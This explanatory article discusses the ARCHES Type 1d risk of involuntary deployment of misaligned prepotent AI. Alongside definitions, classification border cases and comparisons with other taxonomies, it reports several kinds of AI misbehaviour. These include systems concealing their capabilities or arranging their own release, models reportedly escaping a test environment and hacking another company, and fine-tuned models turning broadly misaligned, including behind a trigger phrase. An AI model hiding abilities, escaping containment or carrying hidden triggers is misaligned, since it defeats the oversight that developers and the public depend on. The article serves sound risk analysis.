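# Involuntary deployment of misaligned prepotent AI in the ARCHES risk taxonomy

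## What ARCHES means by misaligned prepotent AI and by its deployment

Involuntary deployment of misaligned prepotent AI is a category of extinction risk in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system that humanity could neither stop nor survive comes into use against the wishes of the team that built it. Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced it in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* as Type 1d, one of five types of event that might bring such a system into use. No cases are known.

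Andrew Critch, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, released ARCHES in June 2020. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in human survival and wanted to know what technical problems it might raise. Most of the text describes 29 research directions, each with a scenario to motivate it and a note on how the research could backfire. They used the scenarios to organise research, and said explicitly that they were not arguing that AI is likely to cause extinction or that preventing extinction should override other ethical priorities. They chose extinction over catastrophe in general because people can agree fairly easily on what extinction is and that it would be bad.

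### Prepotence

In ordinary English, "prepotent" means very powerful or predominant. Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse that transformation.

The second clause has to hold even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that the change should stop. A technology that people could switch off, but don't because they disagree or profit from it, does not meet this condition. A technology whose effects people can redirect but not stop still does. "System" means any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or share a maker, so thousands of programs from rival companies could together make up one prepotent system.

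Nothing in the definition mentions intelligence. Critch and Krueger list three capabilities that might each be enough:

- **Technological autonomy.** The system outperforms the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at independent research and engineering. It might then build other systems that are prepotent. Or it might expand its own physical activity until humans stand where other animals now stand in relation to human industry.
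- **Replication speed.** The system copies itself and uses up physical resources faster than civilisation can intervene. The analogy is a virus that destroys a large organism. The virus is not smarter than its host in any natural sense, and only has to get past the immune system.
- **Social acumen.** The system manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or bit by bit. The precedent they offer is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one person's speech and writing at a time of unrest.

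These arguments support only the claim that it is possible. The virus example fairly illustrates how a fast replicator can beat a cleverer host, but it is weak evidence about software, which needs scarce hardware to run.

Prepotence is easy to confuse with two related terms. "Transformative AI", a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, corresponds roughly to the first clause alone, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that nobody can stop. "Superintelligence", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger avoid building on this concept because a system may not need all those abilities to end humanity. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable also seems to them to rely on the system behaving roughly like a rational agent, which they would rather not assume.

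Thinking in terms of prepotence rather than superintelligence changes how one reads the news. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies' internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, although insiders described them as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The first point might reassure someone waiting for superintelligence, but it doesn't help much if the worry is prepotence, which depends on particular capabilities rather than an average across fields.

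### Misaligned means unsurvivable

AI researchers usually call a system aligned if it behaves in accordance with the values of some person, institution or group. Alignment with humanity as a whole is hard to define because people want different things. Critch and Krueger avoid this problem by using survival as the criterion. They count a prepotent system as misaligned if deploying it would bring about conditions that humans, as a species, could not survive. They call such a system misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, and use "unsurvivable AI" as a synonym.

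This is a very low bar for counting as aligned, since a prepotent system that kept a small human population alive in misery would not be MPAI. Critch and Krueger deliberately set such futures aside, partly to avoid a debate about which futures are as bad as extinction. They also set aside AI that is "extinctive" but not unsurvivable, meaning that it leads humanity to extinction even though people could have saved themselves at every point along the way.

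### The Human Fragility Argument

Why expect a prepotent system to be unsurvivable at all? The answer that Critch and Krueger give is the Human Fragility Argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans can live only within narrow physical limits. They need oxygen, liquid water, complex digestible food, and tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
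2. So most of the states that the Earth could end up in would be fatal to humans.
3. A prepotent system, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale, and nobody can halt or undo the change.
4. If nobody has worked to keep that change within human limits, there is little reason to expect it to stay there. Any single route to ruin is unlikely, but there are many routes, and changes compound over time.
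5. Deploying a prepotent system with no effort to make it safe is therefore likely to end in extinction.

ARCHES adds that more effort and better coordination would lower the risk, but that it is hard to tell by how much without a rigorous theory of global human safety.

The argument works for a system picked at random, and Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet. Its weakness is that nobody generates AI systems arbitrarily. Developers choose the training data, test the results and presumably want to survive. Even if most possible states are fatal, that doesn't determine how likely a fatal outcome is among the states developers aim for.

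Critch and Krueger write that the chance of survival depends on the distribution from which the system comes, which in turn depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety. They decline to say whether moderate effort would be enough, and instead point to two literatures with opposing implications. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that tightly coupled complex systems should fail catastrophically by default, while studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident.

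The argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to deploy a prepotent system, but it doesn't estimate how likely humanity is to survive. A reader who thinks safety research is going well can accept every premise and still expect humanity to survive. The argument is strongest for a system that gets out before its developers have finished making it safe, which is a large part of what Type 1d covers.

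### For and against the term

In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Koch (2020), who has worked on technical AI safety, welcomed the new vocabulary. Koch thought prepotence potentially more useful than superintelligence for analysing existential risk, because an AI could pose such a risk without being superintelligent. Koch also asked whether a superintelligence that is *not* prepotent is a meaningful idea, and whether it could still threaten human existence. On the definitions above, it could still be extinctive if people failed to stop it, but not unsurvivable, because they could stop it.

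Another objection concerns the advice that comes with the term. In a podcast interview that Koch quotes, Critch gave the moral as "don't make prepotent AI". But guaranteeing that nobody ever makes it would require an enforcement regime that nobody could overturn, and that regime would arguably be a prepotent power itself. If so, the idea of avoiding prepotence might be incoherent.

This objection goes too far, because the people who ran such a regime could agree to dissolve it. The regime would therefore not meet the second clause of the definition, however powerful it was. It would become prepotent only if they gave enforcement to machines they could not overrule, which is still a real concern for anyone who plans to use one AI system to police all the others.

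### Deployment events

An MPAI deployment event occurs when an MPAI technology comes into use or when a technology already in use becomes MPAI. Critch and Krueger include the second case because the loss of control from that moment on may be much the same as if the system had been dangerous from the start. They define transformative and prepotent deployment events the same way.

Since every MPAI system is prepotent and every prepotent system is transformative, the three thresholds cannot come in the wrong order:

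T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(MPAI)

Once a system becomes transformative, a huge change to the Earth is coming, but people may still be able to stop or reverse it. Once the system becomes unstoppable, they cannot stop the change, though they may have some ability to steer it. Once it becomes unsurvivable, they can no longer prevent human extinction. A system that is unsurvivable on its first day of use passes all three points at once. Another might transform the economy for years before becoming unstoppable, and become unsurvivable even later.

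Every defence therefore has to work before the third threshold, and some have to work sooner. Once the system reaches the second threshold and becomes prepotent, people can no longer switch it off or roll it back. Between the second and third thresholds, they can at best steer it. Both thresholds may come after launch, however. If a harmless system becomes dangerous during use, people have until it becomes prepotent to notice and switch it off.

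This also means that nobody will ever have past cases to study, because an incident that people contained, investigated and wrote up would not be an instance. The event is the loss of the ability to prevent extinction. Extinction itself could come much later, so humanity might pass the threshold without noticing. Real incidents can only illustrate single steps towards deployment, such as a theft or a failure of containment.

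### When one system builds another

The definition of MPAI depends on the phrase "bring about", and Critch and Krueger acknowledge in a footnote that they have not defined it. They leave open whether system A brings about unsurvivable conditions if it builds system B and B makes the Earth uninhabitable. They note that any scientific claim that a system will *not* bring about such conditions has to settle this question first.

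A technologically autonomous AI might build other prepotent systems, and AI companies already use their models to help make the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing its model Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

If every contribution to a lethal descendant counts, far too many systems would qualify as MPAI, including any coding assistant whose output ended up in such a descendant. Counting only the last system in the chain seems worse, because a system that designs and launches a lethal descendant unprompted would then be classed as harmless.

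The second clause of the definition of prepotence suggests a way to decide whether A or B is the MPAI. If people could still have stopped A from building B once A was running, then A was not unstoppable, and B is the MPAI. If they could not, A was the MPAI, and B was a consequence of its deployment. Critch and Krueger do not propose this test, and it does not clearly settle the case where people had the means to stop A but did not know they needed to. Which system counts as the MPAI matters for Type 1d because the category depends on what a system's developers wanted, and the developers of A may never have heard of B.

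### Whether a model in use inside its laboratory is deployed

Critch and Krueger define a deployment *event* but don't say exactly when a system counts as deployed. This omission was small in 2020 but is big now, because AI companies use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can, and might stop releasing some of them. Mills reported a debate within Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

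*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the developer's own organisation. By this definition, a model at work in the laboratory is deployed. Two 2025 laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, however, define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, as Kwon and Casper explain. Both laws place separate duties on large developers that use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper also point out that a developer may gradually move from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, with no moment that clearly constitutes deployment. Along the way, the model may gain permissions that no outside customer would get, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs,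 often with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

Whether internal use counts as deployment affects how a disaster is classified under ARCHES. Suppose a company's staff use an unreleased model every day, knowing it is dangerous, and it escapes their control. If deployment means release to outsiders, the model was not deployed until it escaped, so its deployment was involuntary. If internal use counts, the company deployed the model on purpose, and the same disaster looks like voluntary deployment, Type 1e.

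Critch and Krueger's reasoning implies a rough middle position. They treat a system that becomes dangerous in use as newly deployed because of the loss of control that follows, and an internal model with enough access could cause the same loss. But their leading example of a Type 1d risk is a team running experiments, behind security measures, on a technology it suspects is MPAI, and they clearly regard that technology as not yet deployed. Routine internal work with broad access to company systems therefore probably counts as deployment, while contained experiments do not. Much of what laboratories now do with their unreleased models falls between these two cases.

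## What makes a deployment involuntary, and how it differs from the other four types

Critch and Krueger classify MPAI deployment events with a decision tree. Its questions are all about the developers: whether one team built the system, what that team understood about it, and whether the team agreed to the deployment. Each answer either determines the type or leads to the next question. Any event that remains after the last question is Type 1e, so the tree covers every possible event.

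### The five types in order

The first question in the tree is whether a single team was mainly responsible for developing the system. If not, the event is Type 1a, uncoordinated development. In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online platform for developing machine-learning software. The system is not prepotent because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither group alone built the prepotent system. Some people in each group may have foreseen this, but both groups had their own reasons to continue.

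If one team built the system but failed to recognise its prepotence, the event is Type 1b. The team may never have checked for prepotence, or may have checked and reached the wrong conclusion. The system may also behave in ways that hide what it can do, so that the team deploys it believing it to be much weaker. This behaviour could arise without any intention to deceive, if a selection process happened to favour systems with hidden capabilities.

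Type 1c covers teams that knew the system was prepotent but failed to recognise that it was misaligned. For example, a team might build a prepotent system to change the world permanently for the better, and overestimate how well it had aligned the system.

In the remaining cases, the team knew that its system was both prepotent and misaligned. If the system was deployed without the team's voluntary permission, the deployment is Type 1d. Critch and Krueger give the example of a team experimenting on a system to learn about its dangers when hackers obtain the code and run it, perhaps without knowing what it is.

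If the developers permitted the deployment, it is Type 1e, voluntary deployment. They might not care whether humanity survives, and launch the system in pursuit of something else.

### What it takes to reach Type 1d

A case counts as Type 1d only if one team built the system, knew or suspected that nobody could stop it, knew or suspected that humanity would not survive it, and did not willingly deploy it. This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "involuntary". If a company unintentionally ended humanity with a product it believed to be safe, that would be Type 1b or 1c.

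Type 1d requires a team to recognise that its model is prepotent, which excludes some accidental escapes. Suppose a team knows that its model lies and breaks rules, but believes that people could always shut it down. If the model escapes and proves unstoppable, the event is Type 1b, even though the team tried to contain it. An AI company seems more likely to hold that mistaken belief than to recognise that its model is prepotent.

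However, the team can still recognise the danger after deployment, because the test is what it understood "prior to the technology being deployed and prepotent", and the deadline passes only once the system is both. For example, a team could launch a harmless system and realise months later that it was becoming prepotent. If the team could no longer recall the system by then, say because thousands of strangers had copies, the event could still be Type 1d. The category can therefore include conversion events, in which a system already in use turns dangerous. Conversion events that developers fail to foresee belong to Type 1b or 1c.

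Critch and Krueger don't say how strong a suspicion has to be. Their example is a team that "suspects" its system is MPAI, which could mean a 60% chance or a 2% chance. With a low threshold, any developer who takes extinction risk seriously would count as suspecting almost any powerful model, and some deployments that would otherwise be Type 1b or 1c would be classified as Type 1d.

### One theft, three types

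Suppose thieves copy a model from a company's servers and run it, and it turns out to be MPAI. The type of event depends on what the company believed about the model. It is Type 1b if the company thought the model was weak, Type 1c if the company thought it was powerful but safe, and Type 1d if the company knew or suspected the danger.

Tighter access, better monitoring and fewer copies of the model weights would also help whatever the company believed. But Critch and Krueger introduce the types by saying that different scenarios might call for different preventive measures. They want a rigorous theory for telling when a system is or might become prepotent, to prevent unrecognised prepotence; a scientific discipline of alignment, to prevent unrecognised misalignment; and measures that help well-meaning developers to recognise and prevent harmful uses of their inventions, to prevent involuntary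 deployment. In this example, good security would have stopped the theft in every version, and a better theory would have helped only if it led the company to improve its security.

Recognising how dangerous a model is would often prevent its theft. Companies presumably decide how much to spend on security partly by how dangerous they think a model is, so an underestimated model is likely to be poorly guarded. This is a reason for the tree to classify the theft of such a model by the earlier misjudgement. But if these thefts count as Type 1b, the size of Type 1d understates how much risk better security could remove, which matters to anyone using the five types to divide up research effort.

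### Border cases

ARCHES describes accidents in which nobody on the team meant to release the system, and unauthorised releases in which someone other than the developers obtains it. A developer who deliberately leaks the system fits neither description. The leak seems to belong under Type 1d because the team as a whole did not permit it, but this reasoning applies only if there is still a team.

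ARCHES treats an institution as a single stakeholder if it is aligned and organised enough internally for an AI system to model it as one person, and describes when that holds as an open research question. It also predicts that success will strain a partnership, since people who were never confident of building the system may not have discussed what to do with it. If one engineer out of two hundred leaves with the weights, the team is intact and the event is Type 1d. If half the engineers release the system over the objections of the other half, there is no longer a single team that could give or refuse permission, and Type 1a looks more accurate. If the chief executive orders the release against the staff's advice, the organisation has arguably consented, which makes it Type 1e.

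Critch and Krueger classify a deployment as Type 1d if a military or terrorist group seizes the code by force and deploys it. They don't discuss developers who are forced at gunpoint to launch the system themselves. That case is presumably Type 1d as well, because the word "voluntary" in "voluntary permission" would add nothing if permission given under threat counted.

Deployment under milder pressure is harder to classify. In discussing game theory between parties who can see into each other's reasoning, ARCHES asks whether the mere existence of a powerful AI system could "intimidate or corrupt its creators" into deploying it harmfully. It compares this to a social media company's constant incentive to increase engagement on its platform. ARCHES does not assign the case to a type, and intimidation sounds involuntary while corruption sounds voluntary. A company that launches because its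 rival is about to launch is also under pressure, but few people would say it had no choice.

Critch and Krueger classify a deployment as Type 1e when morally confusing arguments, from people or perhaps from an AI system, convince developers who would not normally threaten human welfare to go ahead. They call this "confusion". If the system instead tricks its creators into deploying it too early, the deployment is Type 1b or 1c. If the system acquires its own deployment as a goal and achieves it without permission, the deployment is Type 1d. A system that pursued its own release could therefore produce any of these four types, depending on which method worked, and a researcher studying that behaviour would have to gather cases from all four.

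ARCHES counts a deployment as voluntary even if the AI manipulated people into permitting it, though one could object that such permission isn't voluntary. Critch and Krueger don't defend this choice here, but it fits their general practice of treating humans as the main agents, which keeps people responsible for the systems they delegate to. It also prevents developers from excusing a launch by saying that the model persuaded them.

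If a stolen model becomes MPAI only after the thief retrains it, the type depends on who counts as "the development team". If it is the thief, the event is Type 1e when the thief knows what the new model is, and Type 1b or 1c otherwise. If it is the original company, the event could be Type 1d, provided the company foresaw it. If both did a substantial share of the work, it is Type 1a. ARCHES doesn't settle which reading is right. Its discussion of reimplementation security says that careless developers who rebuild AI systems unsafely could cause any type from 1a to 1d, and that malicious or indifferent ones could cause Type 1e.

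The amount of work each party did can be a misleading guide. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, imagines someone flipping a single sign in the objective of a system built to cure cancer, so that it tries to maximise the number of cases. A hacker who did this would have done almost none of the work of developing the system but would be the whole reason it was dangerous.

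### Whether each case has one answer

Critch and Krueger apply the tree loosely. In a passage on relationships between AI systems, they consider a war between such systems that leaves the Earth unsurvivable. They classify the war as Type 1a if warring teams built the systems, or Type 1e if one of those teams recognised that its involvement would make the war unsurvivable. They classify it as "1b, 1c, or 1d" if the developers did not expect or intend the war or its intensity. They also consider a coalition of AI systems that everyone expected but that human institutions failed to work together to stop, and classify it as 1a or 1d.

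Some of this vagueness is harmless. Whether an unintended war is Type 1b, 1c or 1d depends on what the developers understood, which we can't tell from a one-sentence scenario. The coalition's type also depends on missing details. It is Type 1a if several teams built its members, and could be Type 1d if one institution built them all.

The example of a war between rival teams is inconsistent with the decision tree. No single team built the combined system, so the tree stops at Type 1a, before any question about what a team knew. Critch and Krueger presumably meant that a team that knowingly makes a war unsurvivable has deployed MPAI voluntarily. That is reasonable, but their first question rules out that classification.

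ARCHES gives an example of voluntary deployment (Type 1e) in which a military or terrorist organisation develops MPAI in the misguided hope of controlling it to threaten its adversaries. If the organisation believes it could switch the system off, it has failed to recognise prepotence, and the event should be Type 1b. The example fits Type 1e only if the organisation knows that it can't stop the system and merely hopes to steer it.

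The tree puts each deployment under one type once everyone agrees who the team was, what it believed and what counts as permission, but people would dispute those points in the border cases.

### Social conditions that feed Type 1d

Critch and Krueger list four Tier 2 conditions: unsafe development races, economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement, and impaired discussion of existential safety. They explicitly link development races and enfeeblement to Type 1d.

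In a race, competing teams divert resources from safety to get ahead. This mainly raises the risk of Types 1a, 1b and 1c, but Critch and Krueger add that security measures are harder to put in place in a hurry, which makes accidental and unauthorised releases more likely. They also expect a powerful AI system to give outsiders a strong motive to own or share control of it, and other research groups a motive to replicate it. They don't mention theft at that point, but stealing the system would be an obvious shortcut for a group that had fallen behind. A race could therefore weaken a company's security at a time when more people want to break in.

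Human enfeeblement means that people become physically or mentally weaker because AI systems do so much for them. Critch and Krueger argue that if individuals and institutions get worse at making decisions, they may mismanage hazardous technologies left by earlier generations, which raises the risk of Types 1a to 1d. For Type 1d, one might picture a dangerous system that its makers locked away and their successors must keep locked using procedures they no longer fully understand. This is the more speculative link. The nearest evidence they cite concerns the health effects of internet and media technology, and they concede that much of it is observational, which makes it hard to draw clear policy conclusions.

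Critch and Krueger worry about impaired discussion, in which fear of spreading dangerous information could hold back collaboration on safety. But some of the secrecy this fear produces also keeps dangerous systems from being stolen, so a laboratory that guards well against Type 1d may make it harder for outsiders to catch the misjudgements behind Types 1b and 1c.

### Other ways of sorting the same events

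Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a different scheme five years before ARCHES. It sorts dangerous AI into eight categories by whether the system became dangerous before or after deployment and by whether the cause was someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own self-modification. Type 1d is largely about how an already dangerous system came to be deployed, rather than how it became dangerous.

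As a result, Yampolskiy's categories split up events that ARCHES groups together. If hackers steal or modify unfinished source code, that counts as a deliberate act before deployment, as does sabotage by a programmer, tester or "even janitor". If activists help an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory, that counts as a deliberate act *after* deployment, even though its makers never intended to deploy it. Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems could fit several categories. He also considers AI made malevolent on purpose to be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, whereas Type 1d is about developers who mean well.

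Critch returned to the subject in *TASRA* (2023), written with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. *TASRA* criticises Yampolskiy's scheme for assuming that a system's creators share one intention, which may not be true when several AI systems with different makers are involved. Its own tree covers all societal-scale harm from AI, not only extinction, and sorts it by accountability. Like ARCHES, it first separates out cases where no unified group is responsible. It then sorts the remaining cases by what the creators expected and intended, ending with criminal and state weaponisation.

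Critch and Russell's taxonomy has no category for involuntary deployment. They list a laboratory leak under "bigger than expected", the type for AI whose creators did not expect a major impact on society. In their example, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to train its filters, then accidentally leaks the collection, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse it as "scientifically proven insults". They add that failures to contain very powerful systems and data could lead to disasters like Chernobyl.

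The two trees give different groupings for the stolen model. Critch and Russell don't work through this case, so the right-hand column below is an inference from their questions.

| What the company believed | Type in Critch and Krueger | Type in Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| The model was weak | 1b, unrecognised prepotence | 2, bigger than expected |
| It was powerful but safe, and would change society | 1c, unrecognised misalignment | 3, worse than expected |
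| It was dangerous, but would stay locked up | 1d, involuntary deployment | 2, bigger than expected |
| It was dangerous, and someone would probably steal it | 1d, involuntary deployment | 4, wilful indifference |

In the last two rows, a careful team suffers an extraordinary break-in and a reckless team knows its security is hopeless. ARCHES puts both under Type 1d, involuntary deployment, because neither gave permission. The 2023 taxonomy separates them, which matters to anyone writing liability rules, but it groups the careful team with the team that didn't know its model was powerful.

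Critch and Russell argue that a taxonomy has to reveal new risks or suggest helpful interventions, since one could sort risks exhaustively by whether the day of the month is a prime number and learn nothing. By that standard Type 1a does well, because it draws attention to disasters that no single developer would think to look for. Type 1d does less well, because whether a theft belongs in it depends on beliefs that make no difference to the security needed to prevent the theft.

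Another option is to give up exclusive categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether someone intended it, whether humans or AI caused it, and whether one agent or several were involved. It then matches countermeasures to the risk's position on each dimension, such as stronger model security and cybersecurity for intentional harm. The response to a theft would therefore include better security, whatever the company believed about its model. The drawback is that the developers' misjudgement, which is central in ARCHES, no longer defines the case.

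### Critch's own ranking

Critch thought the most likely source of existential risk was side effects of competition among many AI systems and many stakeholders, in areas where industry has no natural incentive to deal with safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's notes to a podcast interview with him about ARCHES. That is closest to Type 1a, rather than Type 1d. Critch and Russell later illustrated such a disaster with a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade with one another, gradually stop serving human needs, and use up resources such as farmland and drinking water, without any AI system being stolen or escaping.

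Incentives give some reason to rank Type 1d lower. A company loses money when someone steals its best model, so it will pay for some protection even if nobody raises the risk of extinction. It has much less reason to pay to prevent harm that its products cause in combination with everyone else's. But a company that weighs only its own losses will still buy too little security, because most of the harm from an extinction would fall on other people. Critch's ranking is also a judgement about relative likelihood, and the notes give no probability, so the risk of involuntary deployment could still be substantial.

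## How a system could be released, or turn dangerous in use, against its developers' wishes

Critch and Krueger divide involuntary deployment into release events, in which an existing MPAI system comes into use without its developers' consent, and conversion events, in which a system already in use becomes MPAI.

### Accidental release

In an accidental release, the developers make a mistake that lets other people deploy their system. Critch and Krueger compare this to a meltdown at a nuclear power plant, where someone is responsible but nobody did it on purpose. The comparison works for blame, but a melting reactor does damage by itself, whereas leaked model weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable computers and runs them.

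A leak is therefore not yet a deployment, and there may still be time to warn whoever has the files. But that person may never have seen the experiments that worried the developers. They may know as little about the danger as the hackers in Critch and Krueger's example, and so have no reason to take precautions.

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta never managed to recall them. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

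LLaMA is a mixed case, since Meta handed out the files on purpose and one of the recipients presumably broke the terms. It is also a poor guide to how a company would guard a model it feared, because Meta didn't regard LLaMA as a threat to humanity and let the public download its successor that July. Today's strongest models need far more hardware than a laptop, which would probably lengthen the time between a leak and use of the leaked model. As with LLaMA, though, nobody could get the files back once they leaked.

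Leading developers still accidentally expose material less sensitive than model weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, recounted that Anthropic left details of Mythos, a model it had not yet announced, in a publicly accessible database. Anthropic presumably guards weights much more closely than descriptions of a model, so this lapse is weak evidence about how likely weights are to leak.

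### Theft by hackers

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of finished weights from a leading AI developer in 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice such a theft or might not disclose it. The confirmed and reported cases involve stolen access or thefts from suppliers.

Mythos is the closest case at a leading developer. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws in software, so it limited access to about 40 companies. On the day of the announcement, a few people in a private online chat reportedly gained access. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location using information other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence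 that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must have already breached the model, which is speculation.

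The case is only a partial analogue for Type 1d, because the group could use Mythos but apparently did not have a copy of it. The model was still running on machines that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so those companies could in principle have cut off the group's access. Someone who has the weights can keep running the model whatever its developer does.

In October 2026, intruders obtained parts of models, though not from a leading developer. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed that a breach early that month had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. The secrets were credentials for accessing other systems. Later that month, intruders broke into an outside cloud provider, used it to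 reach Fireworks' development machines, and took a second group of files.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders reached the development machines on 24 October. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, first heard of an incident on 2 November and learned four days later that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data. If the intruders had taken a complete and dangerous model, they could have been running it for more than a week before its owner knew.

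Running a large stolen model takes expensive computers, which ought to slow thieves down unless they can use someone else's. The Fireworks intruders also ran their own unauthorised work on the company's machines. Google's security researchers describe a wider trade in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. These criminals want money, and nothing suggests that any of them was looking for a dangerous model, but they might unknowingly run one if it looked valuable.

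### Seizure by force

No AI developer is known to have lost a model to a military or terrorist group. The nearest parallel from another hazardous technology is probably the capture of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant by Russian troops in March 2022, after fighting at the site. Ukrainian staff kept operating the plant under occupation.

The plant shows that an army may want a dangerous facility enough to fight over it, and may need the people who know how to run it. But Russia knew what it had captured, while soldiers who seized an AI system might not. An attacker who reaches one copy of the weights can also take it away and make more, which isn't possible with a reactor. An attack by force at least alerts the victims, who might have time to destroy their copies or warn other governments, whereas they may not notice a hack in time to do either.

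### A system that achieves its own deployment

When a running system arranges its own release, no outsider has to decide to run its files, so the escape and the deployment could be the same event.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests that showed models quickly gaining skills relevant to copying themselves, but the institute had no evidence yet of models attempting this spontaneously, as CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) noted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a restricted test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to satisfy the goal of the test, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports several incidents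 across the sector in which agents acted in ways their operators had not intended, including one in the institute's own testing.

In the OpenAI case, the models got out to finish a task and were not trying to deploy themselves. This is a lesser difference from an MPAI deployment event, because deployment could be a useful step towards many other goals, and the developers would not have agreed to it either way. The larger difference is that people could still stop these models, so the incident was a failure of containment without the loss of control that defines an MPAI deployment event.

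### Conversion through use

A system can also turn dangerous after its developers deploy it intentionally. If they don't adequately control what people or other systems do with it after launch, those interactions can turn it into MPAI. Critch and Krueger call this conversion by uncontrolled interactions.

The best experimental evidence that a small later change can have broad effects comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On eight open-ended questions about other subjects, which the researchers had selected, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.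 On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

In control experiments, a model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, as did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the apparent bad intent behind it seems to have mattered too. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared. Its other misbehaviour also appeared almost only with that phrase, so a developer who tested the model without it would have found very little wrong.

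Other groups have reproduced the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

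This is good evidence for one half of conversion, in which a system that is already prepotent becomes misaligned. A customer could fine-tune a model for a narrow purpose and change its conduct in areas that neither the customer nor the developer had thought about. But the training didn't make GPT-4o any harder to switch off, and the experiments don't show how an ordinary system would become prepotent. The easy repair in the OpenAI study is also limited reassurance, because people can retrain a system only while they still control it.

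The results may affect how such a conversion should be classified. Before 2025, a developer could reasonably have said it didn't expect narrow fine-tuning to have broad effects, which points to Type 1c. That claim would be harder to make for a developer that knows of the experiments, believes its system is prepotent and still lets customers fine-tune it.

Public chatbots have also changed after release without anyone retraining the underlying model. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the language model, rather than the model itself, and said the update was live for about 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. The episode fits "uncontrolled interactions" well, since xAI made the update and did not intend the result. But the harm was visible within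 hours, and xAI could reverse the change.

A slower change might be harder to catch. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) list as a warning sign "model and behavior drift", in which a system gradually loses its alignment over successive rounds of deployment. They expect loss of control in general to emerge gradually. That would give developers more time than a sudden change, but no obvious point at which they had to act.

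### Conversion while the system stays the same

Critch and Krueger describe a second kind of conversion, which can happen without any change inside the technology. After the system is deployed, humanity becomes less able to control or survive it, perhaps because a war destroys resources or coordination, and the system doesn't adjust its behaviour to people's greater vulnerability.

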